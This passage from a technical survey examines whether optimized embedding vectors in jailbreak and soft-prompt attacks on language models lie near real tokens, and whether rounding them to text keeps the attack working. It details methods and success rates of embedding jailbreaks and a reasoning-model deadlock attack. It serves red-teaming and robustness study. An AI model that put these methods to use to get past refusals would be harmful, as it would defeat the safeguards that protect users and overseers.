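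The vectors that work for a given text are scattered. In a separate experiment with 64-token passages and Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B, Kuratov and colleagues got different vectors for the same passage from different random starting points. The cosine similarities between these vectors were almost never above 0.8, and they overlapped heavily with the similarities between vectors for different passages. When they moved in a straight line between two solutions, the model made errors at some point in every case they examined.

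Reproducing a passage word for word is a much stricter goal than getting past a refusal, which only requires the model to begin with a short agreeable phrase. Far more vectors probably get past a refusal, and they may form larger regions. The experiment's vectors were also far less constrained than those in the attack by Schwinn and colleagues, because they started from random values and up to 5,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01 could shift a coordinate by roughly 50, compared with at most 0.2 in the attack. A vector that has to stay close to a token may control the model much less precisely.

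## How far optimized embeddings end up from real tokens

An optimizer can't move a vector further than the total length of its steps, so an attack's published settings give an upper bound on how far its vectors can end up from the token embeddings they started at. Most of these bounds are loose, and few studies have measured the actual distance.

### What the step size allows

In the attack by Schwinn and colleagues, $T$ steps of size $a$ move each of the $d$ coordinates by at most $aT$, which gives

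$$\|v_T - v_0\| \le a\,T\sqrt{d}$$

A vector only moves this far if every coordinate keeps going in the same direction throughout the run.

Two other attacks can be compared by the number and size of their steps. *Continuous Embedding Attacks via Clipped Inputs in Jailbreaking Large Language Models* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) replaced the whole prompt with free vectors and ran up to 1,000 sign steps of 0.009. *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) moved the prompt's own vectors in 100 steps of the Adam optimizer, with a learning rate of 0.0003. Adam's steps vary in size but are usually no larger than the learning rate, so multiplying the learning rate by the number of steps gives only an approximate bound on how far each coordinate moved.

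The last column is the bound divided by 1.28, the token length calculated earlier for R1-Llama 8B. All bounds assume 4,096 coordinates, as in Llama 2 7B, but that model's embeddings may be on a different scale from R1-Llama's.

| Attack | Step size | Steps | Largest possible move | In token lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwinn and colleagues, average until the target opening appears | 0.001 | 9 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
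| The same attack, full run on models trained to forget | 0.001 | 100 | 6.4 | 5 |
| The same attack, full run on harmful requests | 0.001 | 200 | 12.8 | 10 |
| Li and colleagues | 0.0003 | 100 | About 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Xu and colleagues, without their extra limit | 0.009 | 1,000 | 576 | 450 |

The first row is the most informative. After nine steps, an optimized vector is less than half a token length from the exclamation mark it started as, and the angle between the two is at most 27 degrees. At the first step where 20 such vectors triggered the target opening, 68.5% of Llama 2's answers contained no refusal phrase. Many successful vectors are therefore probably quite close to a real token.

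This guarantee soon disappears because after 20 steps the vector can have moved by the full length of the token embedding, and from then on the bound no longer restricts its direction. The same run could therefore end near the token embedding if stopped early and far from it if allowed to finish. Schwinn and colleagues did not measure how far their vectors moved, and they left open whether the size of the change an attack needs is related to the model's robustness.

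### Soft prompts that stay away from the vocabulary

Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues (2023) report in *Soft Prompting Might Be a Bug, Not a Feature* that soft prompts occupy regions of the embedding space distinct from those that contain natural language. They argue that comparing soft prompts directly with text may therefore be misleading. Their abstract gives no distance between these regions, which could be close together. For example, a flat boundary can separate a vector just outside the convex hull of the vocabulary from every token, even if the vector is right next to one.

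Sedov, Kadamba and Hachalli Karanam (2024), in *Exploring Embedding Priors in Prompt-Tuning for Improved Interpretability and Control*, tested how much the final position of a soft prompt depends on its starting point. They trained soft prompts of 20 vectors for Llama 3.2 1B, mainly on answering questions about a passage. Some prompts started from random numbers with the same spread in every coordinate. Others started from samples from a Gaussian distribution with the mean and covariance of either the real token embeddings or the embeddings of tokens in the question-answering data.

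One study of "embedding collapse", the tendency of trained vectors to settle near existing tokens, found that whether it happened depended on the starting distribution and the learning rate. Some vectors stayed far from the tokens in the data and partly kept the shape of their starting distribution. All the prompts reached about the same quality, though those that started far from the tokens took longer to train. A starting distribution that avoided the densest part of the vocabulary worked equally well.

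The evidence for these positions comes mostly from two-dimensional plots. Projecting vectors onto a plane can't increase the distances between them, so a gap in the plot is real. An overlap is less reliable, because the vectors may be far apart along the 2,046 dimensions the plot leaves out. Sedov and colleagues also used t-SNE, a plotting method that tries to keep neighbours together but doesn't generally preserve distances.

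The vectors may also have been far from the vocabulary before training began. The paper writes one starting distribution as $\mathcal{N}(0, 0.02)$. If 0.02 is the standard deviation, a vector of 2,048 coordinates has a length of about 0.9, close to the token length of roughly 1 that Shravan's figures imply for this model. If 0.02 is the variance, the length is about 6.4. Even in the first case, a random vector is about 1.35 away from a token at a right angle to it. A trained vector at that distance may not have moved much.

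### Meaningful neighbours at a large distance

Lester and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. The five tokens nearest to a trained vector tended to be variants or close synonyms of one word, and random vectors showed no such pattern. The team took this as a sign that soft prompts learn something word-like.

Their result is compatible with large distances because they ranked tokens by cosine similarity. Suppose all token embeddings have length 1, a vector starts as the embedding of "technology", and training moves it a distance of 5 at a right angle to that embedding, in a direction unrelated to the rest of the vocabulary.

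| Token | Cosine with the start | Cosine with the moved vector |
|---|---|---|
| "technology" | 1 | 0.20 |
| A variant such as "technologies" | 0.6 | About 0.12 |
| Best match among 128,256 unrelated tokens | About 0.07 | About 0.07 |

The vector is now five token lengths from where it started, yet "technology" is still its nearest token and the variants come next. A list of neighbours would therefore look meaningful even though the vector is far outside the vocabulary. A plot of distances would show how far it has moved, as would its cosine of 0.20 with the nearest token.

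The starting point also affects which neighbours a trained vector has. Unlike a vector that starts from random numbers, one that starts as a real word already has that word's variants as neighbours, and it keeps them if training doesn't change their order. Comparing trained vectors with random ones therefore can't show whether training produced the meaningful neighbours or merely preserved them. A better comparison would start from the same words and move them as far as training did, but in random directions.

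### Prompt waywardness

Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt Waywardness*, asked whether a soft prompt could do one task while its nearest tokens spell out something unrelated. Their hypothesis is that this works for any text. For a given model, task and prompt length, let $p^*$ be the best soft prompt, $\ell$ the test loss and $\Delta$ a small number. The hypothesis says that for every text $t$ of that length there is a soft prompt $\tilde{p}$ with

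$$|\ell(\tilde{p}) - \ell(p^*)| < \Delta \quad\text{and}\quad \operatorname{round}(\tilde{p}) = t$$

They tested it on GPT-2 with five classification tasks and 62 target texts. Of these texts, 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were random sentences from a large text collection. Each soft prompt started as the embeddings of its target text, and training minimized

$$\ell(p) + \gamma\,\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\|p_i - e_{t_i}\|^2$$

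where $L$ is the number of tokens and $e_{t_i}$ the embedding of the $i$-th token in the target text. The second term penalizes distance from the text, and $\gamma$ was usually 0.01. For comparison, they trained prompts of the same length without the penalty.

The table gives averages for GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters). The last column is the F1 score for word overlap between the rounded prompt and the target text. A score of 94% or more usually means at most one word differs.

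| Task | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy near an unrelated text | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two classes | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| Film reviews, five classes | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Subjective or objective | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| Type of question | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

With one soft prompt, a model sorted news articles by topic with 89.2% accuracy, although the prompt's nearest tokens spelled out an instruction to combine two facts into a conclusion. With another, it rated film reviews, although the nearest tokens formed a line of C++ code. Keeping prompts near a correct description of the task didn't help. Their average relative loss of accuracy was 1.6%, compared with 1.4% for prompts kept near unrelated texts.

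The averages leave some doubt, because when a word did change, the new word sometimes suited the task. In a prompt for rating films, for example, "passive sheep" became "terrible sheep". One or two vectors may therefore have produced much of the effect by moving away from their tokens. This can't explain every case, because the two examples above matched their target texts perfectly.

Larger models lost less accuracy. On film reviews, the relative loss was 1.2% for the smallest GPT-2 and 0.2% for the largest, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Khashabi and colleagues suggest that deeper networks are more expressive with respect to their inputs, so even a small region around a token contains vectors for many tasks. Four sizes of one model family are weak evidence for a general trend, and none of the tasks involved getting a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse.

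### What matching a text says about distance

The overlap score can be high even when the optimized vectors are far from the tokens they round to. Khashabi and colleagues rounded each vector to the token with the highest dot product, and multiplying a vector by any positive number doesn't change which token that is. This method can't recover a token inside the convex hull of the vocabulary, because some corner of the hull always has a dot product at least as high. That may explain a few of the mismatches.

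The distance penalty is more direct evidence, but it is also fairly weak. Training starts at the text itself, where the penalty is zero, so if a prompt lowers the total loss, its penalty can't exceed the reduction in task loss. If the task loss falls by 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.01, the average squared distance can be as high as 100, which is a distance of about 10 per vector. The true distances may be much smaller, but the main text doesn't give them.

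In *Wayward Concepts in Multimodal Models*, Trabucco, Gurinas and colleagues (2025) tracked how far trained embeddings ended up from their starting words. They studied three models that connect text with images: an image generator, an object detector and an image classifier. They trained 4,800 new word embeddings for 40 visual concepts, starting from related and unrelated words. One vector whose nearest word was "cat" made the image generator draw a vase.

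The study found working vectors in a small ball around unrelated words for all three models, and plotted performance against distances from 0.1 to 1.0. These vectors worked about as well as those near related words. This is evidence that working vectors can lie close to real words, although the study's comparison of them to adversarial attacks on the text encoder, the part of the model that reads the prompt, may suggest that they lie far away. The distances don't carry over to a chat model, because how close a vector is relative to the spacing between words depends on each model's embedding table.

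The changes were specific to both the starting word and the model, so a change that turns "cat" into a vase for the image generator cannot be relied on to do the same to other words. Trabucco and colleagues call the embedding space fractured because solutions for the same concept are scattered all over it. This fits the finding by Sedov and colleagues that very different positions can give the same quality. The optimizer tends to find a solution near where it starts, so its final position is one place that works and gives little information about where the others are.

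### A jailbreak whose vectors round to the original prompt

Li and colleagues test the same idea on refusals with an attack that changes the vectors of the harmful request itself, without adding any. Schwinn and his colleagues had avoided changing the request's vectors because they feared overfitting, which could make the answers worse. Li and colleagues report that, for every model, replacing each changed vector with the token closest to it by cosine similarity recovered the original prompt exactly.

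The tests covered Vicuna 7B, Llama 2 7B, Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B, using the harmful requests compiled by Zou and colleagues. An answer counted as harmful only if GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both judged it so. The attack succeeded on 72% to 79% of these requests, depending on the model. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, it succeeded on 38% to 50%.

Their own runs of the 2024 attack with appended vectors did worse, at 18% to 49% on the first set. The new attack's closeness to real tokens is unlikely to be the reason, since it could also change every position in the prompt instead of a short block at the end, and it made up to four attempts at each request. Still, the new attack shows that vectors can get past a refusal while staying near their tokens.

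The paper presents the 0% text change rate as a result, but elsewhere calls it a property of the method "rather than an empirical metric". Nothing in the update rule forces a vector to keep its token. The attack penalizes squared distance, but with a weight of only 0.0001, so if ten vectors each moved by 1, the penalty would add 0.001 to the loss.

The small number of steps is a better explanation. On the R1-Llama scale, two unrelated tokens are about 1.81 apart, so a vector has to move 0.905 towards another token before it rounds to that token. The attack allows a total movement of about 1.9, so nearly half of it would have to be directly towards the other token. This is unlikely when the optimizer isn't targeting a particular token. Close variants of a word are easier to reach, so the result still needed checking.

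Even with a change rate of 0%, the vectors may have moved far, since rounding by cosine can still return the original token, as in the "technology" example. Here the step size limits the move to about one and a half token lengths, but the main text doesn't report the actual distance.

### Very small measured moves

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured the distances between altered embeddings and real tokens in *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning*. They trained Llama 3.2 3B on a series of tasks, making small changes to embeddings so that learning a new task would disturb the earlier ones less. Each change was a single gradient step, chosen to make the current task harder, with a total length of at most 0.1 across the whole input.

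The paper then rounded every changed vector to the nearest token by cosine similarity. The margin is the vector's cosine similarity to the original token minus its similarity to the closest other token, and the table gives the smallest margin for each task. The paper reports all its values multiplied by 100, and the table shows them without that scaling.

| Task | Total move | Average move per token | Tokens changed | Smallest margin |
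|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger in tweets | 0.047 | 0.0075 | 0% | 0.078 |
| Emotions in tweets | 0.038 | 0.0067 | 0% | 0.133 |
| News topics | 0.045 | 0.0046 | 0% | 0.078 |
| Logical relation of two sentences | 0.047 | 0.0030 | 0% | 0.075 |
| One-sentence summaries | 0.051 | 0.0013 | 0% | 0.073 |
| Headlines | 0.057 | 0.0013 | 0% | 0.073 |

The average move per token is smaller in longer inputs because all the tokens share the same limit. Liu and colleagues write that such changes can "substantially modify continuous representations" while leaving the text unchanged, but the change at the input is tiny. If token embeddings have a length of about 1, as Shravan's figures imply for the smaller Llama 3.2 1B, the average move is less than 1% of that length.

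The margins therefore reflect the embedding table more than the changes. A vector that has barely moved has a cosine of almost 1 with its own token, so a margin of 0.073 means that the closest other token has a cosine of about 0.93 with the vector. Two tokens of length 1 with that cosine are about 0.38 apart, and rounding would switch between them only after a move of about 0.19. Even if the whole change fell on one token, it would be less than a third of that distance, so a change rate of 0% was almost certain in advance.

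Moves this small can still affect what a model does. Liu and colleagues tested their trained models on five kinds of altered input. Four moved the embeddings by similarly small amounts, one of them at random, and the fifth changed 5% or 10% of the words. Without the protective training, the average score fell from 55.2 on clean inputs to 37.5 on altered ones. The average doesn't show how much each alteration contributed, and lowering a model's score on these tasks is much easier than getting it to answer a forbidden request in detail.

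### More vectors, smaller moves

Xu and colleagues limited their attack in a different way. After each step, they clipped every coordinate to a range around its average over the vocabulary. Let $\bar{e}_i$ be the average of coordinate $i$, $\sigma_i$ its standard deviation and $\alpha$ a multiplier. The optimized vectors then satisfy

$$|v_i - \bar{e}_i| \le \alpha\,\sigma_i \quad\text{for every } i, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \|v - \bar{e}\| \le \alpha\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$$

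The square root on the right is the typical (root-mean-square) distance of a token from the average embedding. Clipping at $\alpha = 5$ therefore still lets a vector go five times as far from the average as a typical token. This assumes that the clipping range uses standard deviations, as described in the paper's text, although the paper's notation is for variances. With variances, the range would be narrower than a single step on the R1-Llama scale.

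Clipping was meant to keep the answers readable, because long runs often made the model repeat itself. The table shows the success rates on LLaMA 7B after 1,000 steps. An answer counted as a success if it started with the target text, contained no refusal phrase and wasn't mostly repetition.

| Number of vectors | $\alpha = 5$ | $\alpha = 7$ | $\alpha = 10$ | $\alpha = 20$ | No clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
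| 1 | 8% | 63% | 85% | 95% | 88% |
| 40 | 83% | 82% | 62% | Not given | 62% |
| 100 | 60% | 60% | 45% | Not given | 30% |

A single vector rarely worked in the narrowest range and needed a wider one, while 40 vectors worked best in the narrowest range. The soft prompts of Khashabi and colleagues show a similar pattern. Word overlap fell below 60% when the target text had only four tokens, but was close to 100% for texts of 14 tokens or more. Apparently, several vectors can produce the effect together, so each can stay closer to real tokens.

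The two results support this only indirectly. Clipping limits a vector's distance from the average embedding, but a clipped vector may still be far from every token. In the runs with 40 or 100 vectors, clipping also helped by preventing repetition, which has little to do with how much room the attack needs. The image models may be an exception, since a single vector near an unrelated word was enough there.

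### Comparing the studies

The table summarizes these results. "No distance" means that the study's main text doesn't give the distance between the trained vectors and tokens.

| Study | Model | Starting point | Limit on the vectors | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lester and colleagues | T5 | Random numbers, words or answer labels | None | Nearest tokens by cosine | Often variants of one word |
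| Bailey and colleagues | Not named in abstract | Not given in abstract | Not given in abstract | Not given in abstract | Regions distinct from natural language |
| Sedov and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B | Several random distributions | None | Two-dimensional plots | Near or far, depending on the start |
| Schwinn and colleagues | Four 7B models | Exclamation marks | Number of steps only | No distance | At most 12.8 (calculated) |
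| Xu and colleagues | LLaMA 7B | Random tokens or similar noise | 5 to 20 standard deviations per coordinate | No distance | At most 5 to 20 times a typical token's distance from the average (calculated) |
| Khashabi and colleagues | GPT-2 | An unrelated text | Penalty on squared distance | Word overlap; no distance | 86% to 98% |
| Trabucco and colleagues | Three image-text models | Related or unrelated words | Small ball around the word | Distance from start | Working vectors near unrelated words |
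| Li and colleagues | Four models, 3B to 7B | The prompt itself | Weak penalty, few steps | Tokens changed; no distance | 0% |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | The input itself | Total move of 0.1 | Average move per token | 0.0013 to 0.0075 |

How far an optimized vector ends up from real tokens depends mostly on where it starts, how long the optimizer runs and whether anything pulls it back toward them. Premise 1 of the argument against embedding attacks, that optimized vectors lie far from real tokens, is therefore false as a general claim. It may well be true of soft prompts that start from random numbers or train for thousands of steps. But an effective vector can also be close to a real token. The best evidence for this in chat models is the jailbreak by Li and colleagues, where rounding each vector to its nearest token returns the request that the model would normally refuse.

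None of these studies divides the distance to the nearest token by the spacing between tokens, so their results are hard to compare across models. The newest chat models they test, Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B, are small. Measurements on current large models with separate input and output embedding tables would be particularly useful, because their token embeddings are arranged differently from those of many small models.

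The most useful missing measurement is the smallest distance embeddings must move to get past a refusal, both when an attack changes one vector and when it changes many. Researchers could find it by rerunning an attack with progressively tighter distance limits and judging the complete answers. They could also test random moves of the same length to see whether the direction matters or the model responds badly to any disturbance of that size. They can't determine either from a distance recorded only at the end of a run, because the attack may have succeeded long before it stopped.

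## What is lost when an embedding is rounded to the nearest token

Rounding an optimized prompt to its nearest tokens often destroys the attack. The direction rounding moves a vector can matter as much as the distance, although a common explanation is that the nearest token is too far away.

### The tolerance radius

Let $v$ be an optimized input for which the attack works, and let $t(u)$ be the distance that $v$ can move in direction $u$ before the attack stops working. The tolerance radius is the smallest such distance over all directions:

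$$r(v) = \inf_{\|u\|=1} t(u)$$

The attack still works if rounding moves $v$ by less than $r(v)$. It may also work after a longer move, because in most directions $v$ can move further than in the worst one before the attack fails.

An attack that uses several vectors must still work after all of them are rounded. If rounding moves vector $i$ by a distance $\delta_i$, the total move is $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$. For twenty vectors that are each 1 away from the nearest token, the total is about 4.5.

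The four-token model shows how much the direction matters. It misbehaves when the two coordinates of the summed input have a product above 0.05.

| Optimized input | Tolerance radius | Move caused by rounding | Does the attack survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.044 | 0.14 | No |
| (0.3, 0) and (0, 0.3) | 0.076 | 0.99 | Yes |

In the second row, rounding moves the input 13 times as far as the tolerance radius. But it also lengthens both vectors, which raises their product from 0.09 to 1. The vector (0.9, 0.1) can move 1.2 directly away from its nearest token before the attack fails, but only 0.067 towards it.

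For real transformers, researchers can work with only tiny radii in proofs. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) considers changes of at most 0.001 to 0.002 per coordinate in BERT-tiny, a very small version of BERT. The median token in that model differs from its closest neighbour by 0.106 in at least one coordinate, and even the closest pair differs by 0.030. An attack may still work after much larger changes than proofs can cover, so the practical test is to round the vectors and run the model.

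### One vector for a reasoning model

In *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025), Mohan Zhang, Yihua Zhang and colleagues optimized a single vector to keep a reasoning model from finishing its answer. They placed the vector before a maths problem and trained it to make the model more likely to start its next sentence with a word such as "Wait" or "But".

The team used 20 hard problems with 100 sample answers each and ran the Adam optimizer for 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.001. In a preliminary test on 50 problems, R1-Llama 8B reached the 4,000-token limit on all of them with the vector in place. Without it, the model reached the limit on 2% of them and used 921 tokens on average.

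The team then replaced the vector with the nearest token, and the attack loss typically returned to its level before training. They tried several ways around this, all on R1-Llama:

| Experiment | Setting | Before rounding | After rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolation | Points on a straight line between two solutions from different random seeds | Low loss near both ends | High loss along the whole line |
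| Gaussian noise | Random noise added at each training step, with a standard deviation of up to 0.2 per coordinate | Training converged | High loss at every noise level |
| Repeated rounding | Rounding every 300 steps, then further training | Loss fell again after each rounding | Loss jumped each time, and the jumps did not shrink |
| Other distance measures | Sum of absolute differences or cosine, also after reducing the number of dimensions | Loss fell again after each rounding | Large jumps remained |
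| More vectors | Ten vectors instead of one | Loss fell faster after each rounding | Large jumps remained |

The interpolation and noise experiments measured the loss on ten test samples after rounding, but did not count how often the model failed to finish. The loss is a reasonable proxy, but a token that made answers somewhat longer without keeping the model from finishing could look like a complete failure.

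The interpolation tests only one direction from each solution, so it can't give the tolerance radius. The loss stayed fairly stable close to both solutions, so the model's response can't be extremely jagged there, at least along this line. This bears on Patel and colleagues' suggestion that the response between tokens may be very jagged because training never covers that space.

The rounded half of the interpolation is weaker evidence than its number of points suggests. With one vector, each point rounds to a single token, and neighbouring points often round to the same one, so the whole line may be a test of only a handful of tokens.

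Repeated rounding probably failed because the training in between did not account for it, so the optimizer could move the embeddings away from real tokens again after each rounding. In 300 steps, Adam can move each coordinate by about 0.3, which across all coordinates adds up to 15 token lengths on the R1-Llama scale.

### Noise ten times as long as a token

The noise experiment is puzzling. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 in each of 4,096 coordinates has a length of about 0.2 × 64 = 12.8, while a typical token embedding in R1-Llama has a length of about 1.28. If the optimized vector stayed that short, its nearest token would be at most 2.6 away. The attack would then have withstood random moves of about 12.8 in training but failed when rounding moved the vector by 2.6 or less.

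One possible explanation is that the vector grew. Adam's settings allowed each coordinate to move by about 1 in total, so the vector could have reached a length of about 64. The team had turned off weight decay, which would have counteracted this growth by shrinking the trained numbers slightly at every step. Noise also favours long vectors in a model that normalizes its input, because the same noise changes the direction of a long vector less than that of a short one.

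| Length of the optimized vector | In token lengths | Typical change of direction from the noise | Smallest possible distance to a token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.28 | 1 | 84° | 0 |
| 12.8 | 10 | 45° | 11.5 |
| 64 | 50 | 11° | 63 |

These figures assume that the team discarded the noise after each step and that all token embeddings have the same length. In the last row, rounding moves the vector about five times as far as the noise does, which resolves the puzzle.

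The cosine experiment partly tests this explanation. If the vector had only grown longer while pointing in some token's direction, rounding by cosine would have found that token, and the two would have had the same effect on the first attention step. But rounding by cosine also failed, so either the vector did not point in any token's direction, or the attack depended on the vector's length, which still affects later layers.

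The other explanation works even if the vector stayed short. Noise is spread over 4,096 directions, so it typically moves the vector by only 0.2 in any one direction. Suppose the attack fails if the vector moves more than 0.7 in one particular direction. Noise would move it that far about once in 4,300 draws, so this probably wouldn't happen in 1,000 training steps.

The optimizer moves the vector away from its starting token in directions that make the attack work, and rounding may undo this movement. In the extreme case, the jailbreak by Li and colleagues, rounding returns the original prompt and so undoes the entire attack.

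Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out how much protection against a worst-case move one can infer from success under random noise. Their method adds noise to many copies of an input and takes a majority vote among a classifier's answers. With two possible answers, if a share $p$ of the copies gives the winning answer, no move shorter than

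$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the result of the vote. Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, and $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $p$. For $\sigma = 0.2$ and $p = 0.99$, the guaranteed radius is about 0.47, although the noise has a length of 12.8.

No better guarantee is possible from $p$ and $\sigma$ alone, because for any longer move, some classifier with the same $p$ changes its answer. Guaranteeing a radius of 1.81, the distance between two unrelated tokens on the R1-Llama scale, would require the attack to fail in fewer than 1 in $10^{19}$ noisy copies, which no experiment could check.

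The gap also occurs in practice. Cohen and colleagues used noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 and could guarantee correct answers on 49% of ImageNet test images against changes of length up to 0.5. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, that noise has a length of about 97, nearly 200 times the guaranteed radius of 0.5.

The noise experiment on R1-Llama used no majority vote, so it lacks even the smaller guarantee. Its result is therefore compatible with a tolerance radius far below 12.8.

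The team did not test whether the vector's growth or its direction caused the failure, and they report neither the trained vector's length nor its distance to the nearest token. A simple test would be to move the vector towards its nearest token in small steps and compare the loss at each step with the loss after a random move of the same length. If only the moves towards the token broke the attack, distance alone could not explain the failure.

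### Rounding during the search

A search can account for rounding from the start by rounding after every step, but small steps may never reach another token. On the R1-Llama scale, an Adam step at a learning rate of 0.001 moves the vector about 0.064, while the midpoint between two unrelated tokens is about 0.9 away, so rounding would return the vector to the same token every time.

Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, avoid this with a method called PEZ, which keeps two versions of the prompt. At each step, it rounds the continuous version $p$ to real tokens, computes the gradient for those tokens, and applies it to $p$:

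$$p' = \operatorname{round}(p), \qquad p \leftarrow p - \gamma\,\nabla_{p'}\mathcal{L}(p')$$

Here $\gamma$ is the learning rate. The loss now measures how well real tokens work, and small steps accumulate in $p$ until a different token is nearest. At the scale above, this change takes about 15 steps straight towards the new token. After the last step, PEZ rounds $p$ once more and returns the tokens.

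Patel and colleagues tried PEZ with T5-small on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The model answered 62% correctly with the best soft prompt in five trials, compared with 38% with either the best PEZ prompt or no prompt. They concluded that PEZ had failed to converge.

That comparison is weak evidence about rounding because it involves one small model, one dataset and few trials. The two scores also add up to exactly 100%, as they would if the model always gave one answer with the soft prompt and the other with the PEZ prompt. In that case, the soft prompt would encode only which answer was more common.

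Wen and colleagues had better results on GPT-2 Large. The table shows accuracies for their version of PEZ that also favours fluent text. The last column gives the share of the soft prompt's improvement that PEZ achieved.

| Task | No learned prompt | PEZ | Soft prompt | Share of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 80.8% | 88.1% | 93.4% | 58% |
| News topics, two examples per class | 58.3% | 70.9% | 74.9% | 76% |
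| News topics, four examples per class | 58.3% | 74.2% | 79.9% | 73% |
| Yes-or-no questions (T5-small, Patel and colleagues) | 38% | 38% | 62% | 0% |

The film review result somewhat overstates how well PEZ performs, because it averages the five prompts that scored best in validation. FluentPrompt, a rival method that rounds after every step, did about as well on that task, with 88.3%. It used learning rates of 1 to 10, compared with 0.1 to 0.5 for PEZ, which fits the point that small steps make little progress when each one is followed by rounding.

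Some useful soft prompts have token counterparts that achieve part of the same effect. But sorting reviews is much easier than getting past a refusal, and none of these results involves a chat model.

### Keeping the vectors from drifting away

Another approach optimizes free vectors but penalizes them for moving too far out. Chacko, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models Using Regularized Relaxation*, add a pull towards the average token embedding $\bar{e}$:

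$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\|v_i - \bar{e}\|^2$$

where $m$ is the number of optimized vectors and $\lambda$ the strength of the pull. In the models they tested, the average embedding is close to zero, so they used ordinary weight decay to produce nearly the same effect. After training, they rounded each vector to the nearest token.

They used 50 harmful requests from each of four datasets and started from 20 exclamation marks. An answer counted as a success only if one model judged it harmful and another gave it a harm score above 10. For comparison, they ran GCG and the embedding attack by Schwinn and colleagues, and rounded the embedding attack's vectors in the same way.

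| Model | Embedding attack, rounded | GCG | Regularized relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5% | 10% | 31.5% |
| Vicuna 7B | 14% | 21% | 48% |
| Falcon 7B | 13% | 45.5% | 45.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.5% | 45% | 60.5% |
| MPT 7B | 17% | 42% | 42% |

The successes in the first column don't necessarily mean that any attack survived rounding. The comparison has no results for the requests alone or for the requests with the original exclamation marks, and some of these models may have answered without an attack. Mistral's 24.5% is the most doubtful case.

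Weight decay's pull towards the average explains only part of the improvement. In a separate test by Chacko and colleagues, adding weight decay to their method raised success from 26.5% to 34.5% on Llama 2 and from 17.5% to 36% on Vicuna. Weight decay accounts for most of the improvement on Vicuna. On Llama 2, however, the method was already far ahead of the rounded embedding attack without it, so other changes must account for most of that lead, perhaps the limits on gradient size or the changing learning rate.

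A pull towards the average token embedding can help by stopping a vector from growing, which keeps it closer to the tokens. A vector ten token lengths long, at a right angle to a token, is about 10 token lengths away from it, while a vector one token length long is only about 1.4 away. The pull can't bring a vector right up to a typical token, because the average is not itself a token. In an embedding table like Llama 2's, where most tokens are nearly at right angles to each other, a typical token is about one token length from the average.

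The improvement from weight decay thus fits the idea that growth makes rounding harder. It doesn't establish what happened on R1-Llama, where the attack had one vector instead of 20 and a different goal. Too much weight decay could also cause problems, since vectors near the average would round to tokens with unusually short embeddings, many of them barely trained.

*Reward Under Attack* (2026) describes a search that optimizes weights over the vocabulary for each position instead of unconstrained embedding coordinates. It targeted process reward models, which score the individual steps of a solution. On one model, 100 optimized tokens raised the average score from 0.237 to 0.954. The region of high scores around these tokens was 2.2 times as large as the one around random tokens, so a text that works can have a considerable region of high scores around it. But the search was unreliable.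 Another model's score rose only from 0.287 to 0.352 with 50 tokens, and a third model's fell.

Khashabi and colleagues warn that a search that rewards both performance and a readable nearest text can produce a prompt whose nearest text is unrelated to its performance. PEZ avoids this problem because it measures the loss on the rounded prompt.

### What a failed rounding rules out

Rounding 20 vectors to their nearest tokens gives only one of the roughly $10^{90}$ sequences of that length possible with Llama 2's vocabulary. If that sequence doesn't produce the same behaviour as the vectors, another text of the same or a different length still may.

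The adversarial embedding for R1-Llama is a single vector, so researchers could compare it with every text of the same length by trying each of the 128,256 tokens in the model's vocabulary. Even if every token failed, a phrase of several tokens might still keep the model from finishing.

On Llama 2, the rounded vectors from the attack by Schwinn and colleagues succeeded on 10 of 200 requests, and those from regularized relaxation succeeded on 63 of the same requests. So for at least 53 requests, a working token sequence existed, but rounding the first attack's vectors did not produce one.

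## Whether any text can produce the same internal state or behaviour

Rounding tests only one text, and there are far too many others to try them all. A mathematical argument about internal states can cover every text at once, but the evidence on behaviour comes mostly from experiments in which researchers looked for a text with the same effect and sometimes found one.

### Why two prompts almost never share a state

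Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that different prompts almost never lead to the same activation, even though several steps in a transformer discard information. Normalization, for example, removes a vector's length, and attention averages many vectors into one.

Let $r(s;\theta)$ be the state that a model with weights $\theta$ computes at the last token of prompt $s$. Two different prompts $s$ and $s'$ share a state exactly when

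$$h(\theta) = \|r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta)\|^2 = 0$$

The proof shows that hardly any weights satisfy this equation:

1. Every operation in the model is real-analytic, which means that a convergent power series describes it around each point. The same is then true of $h$.
2. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set without volume. The function $x^2 + y^2 - 1$, for instance, is zero on a circle, which has no area.
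3. To rule out "zero everywhere", it is enough to find one set of weights that gives the two prompts different states. If the prompts end in different tokens, one can switch off all attention and feed-forward steps, so that the state is just the last token's embedding. If they differ earlier, one attention head can carry the difference to the last position.
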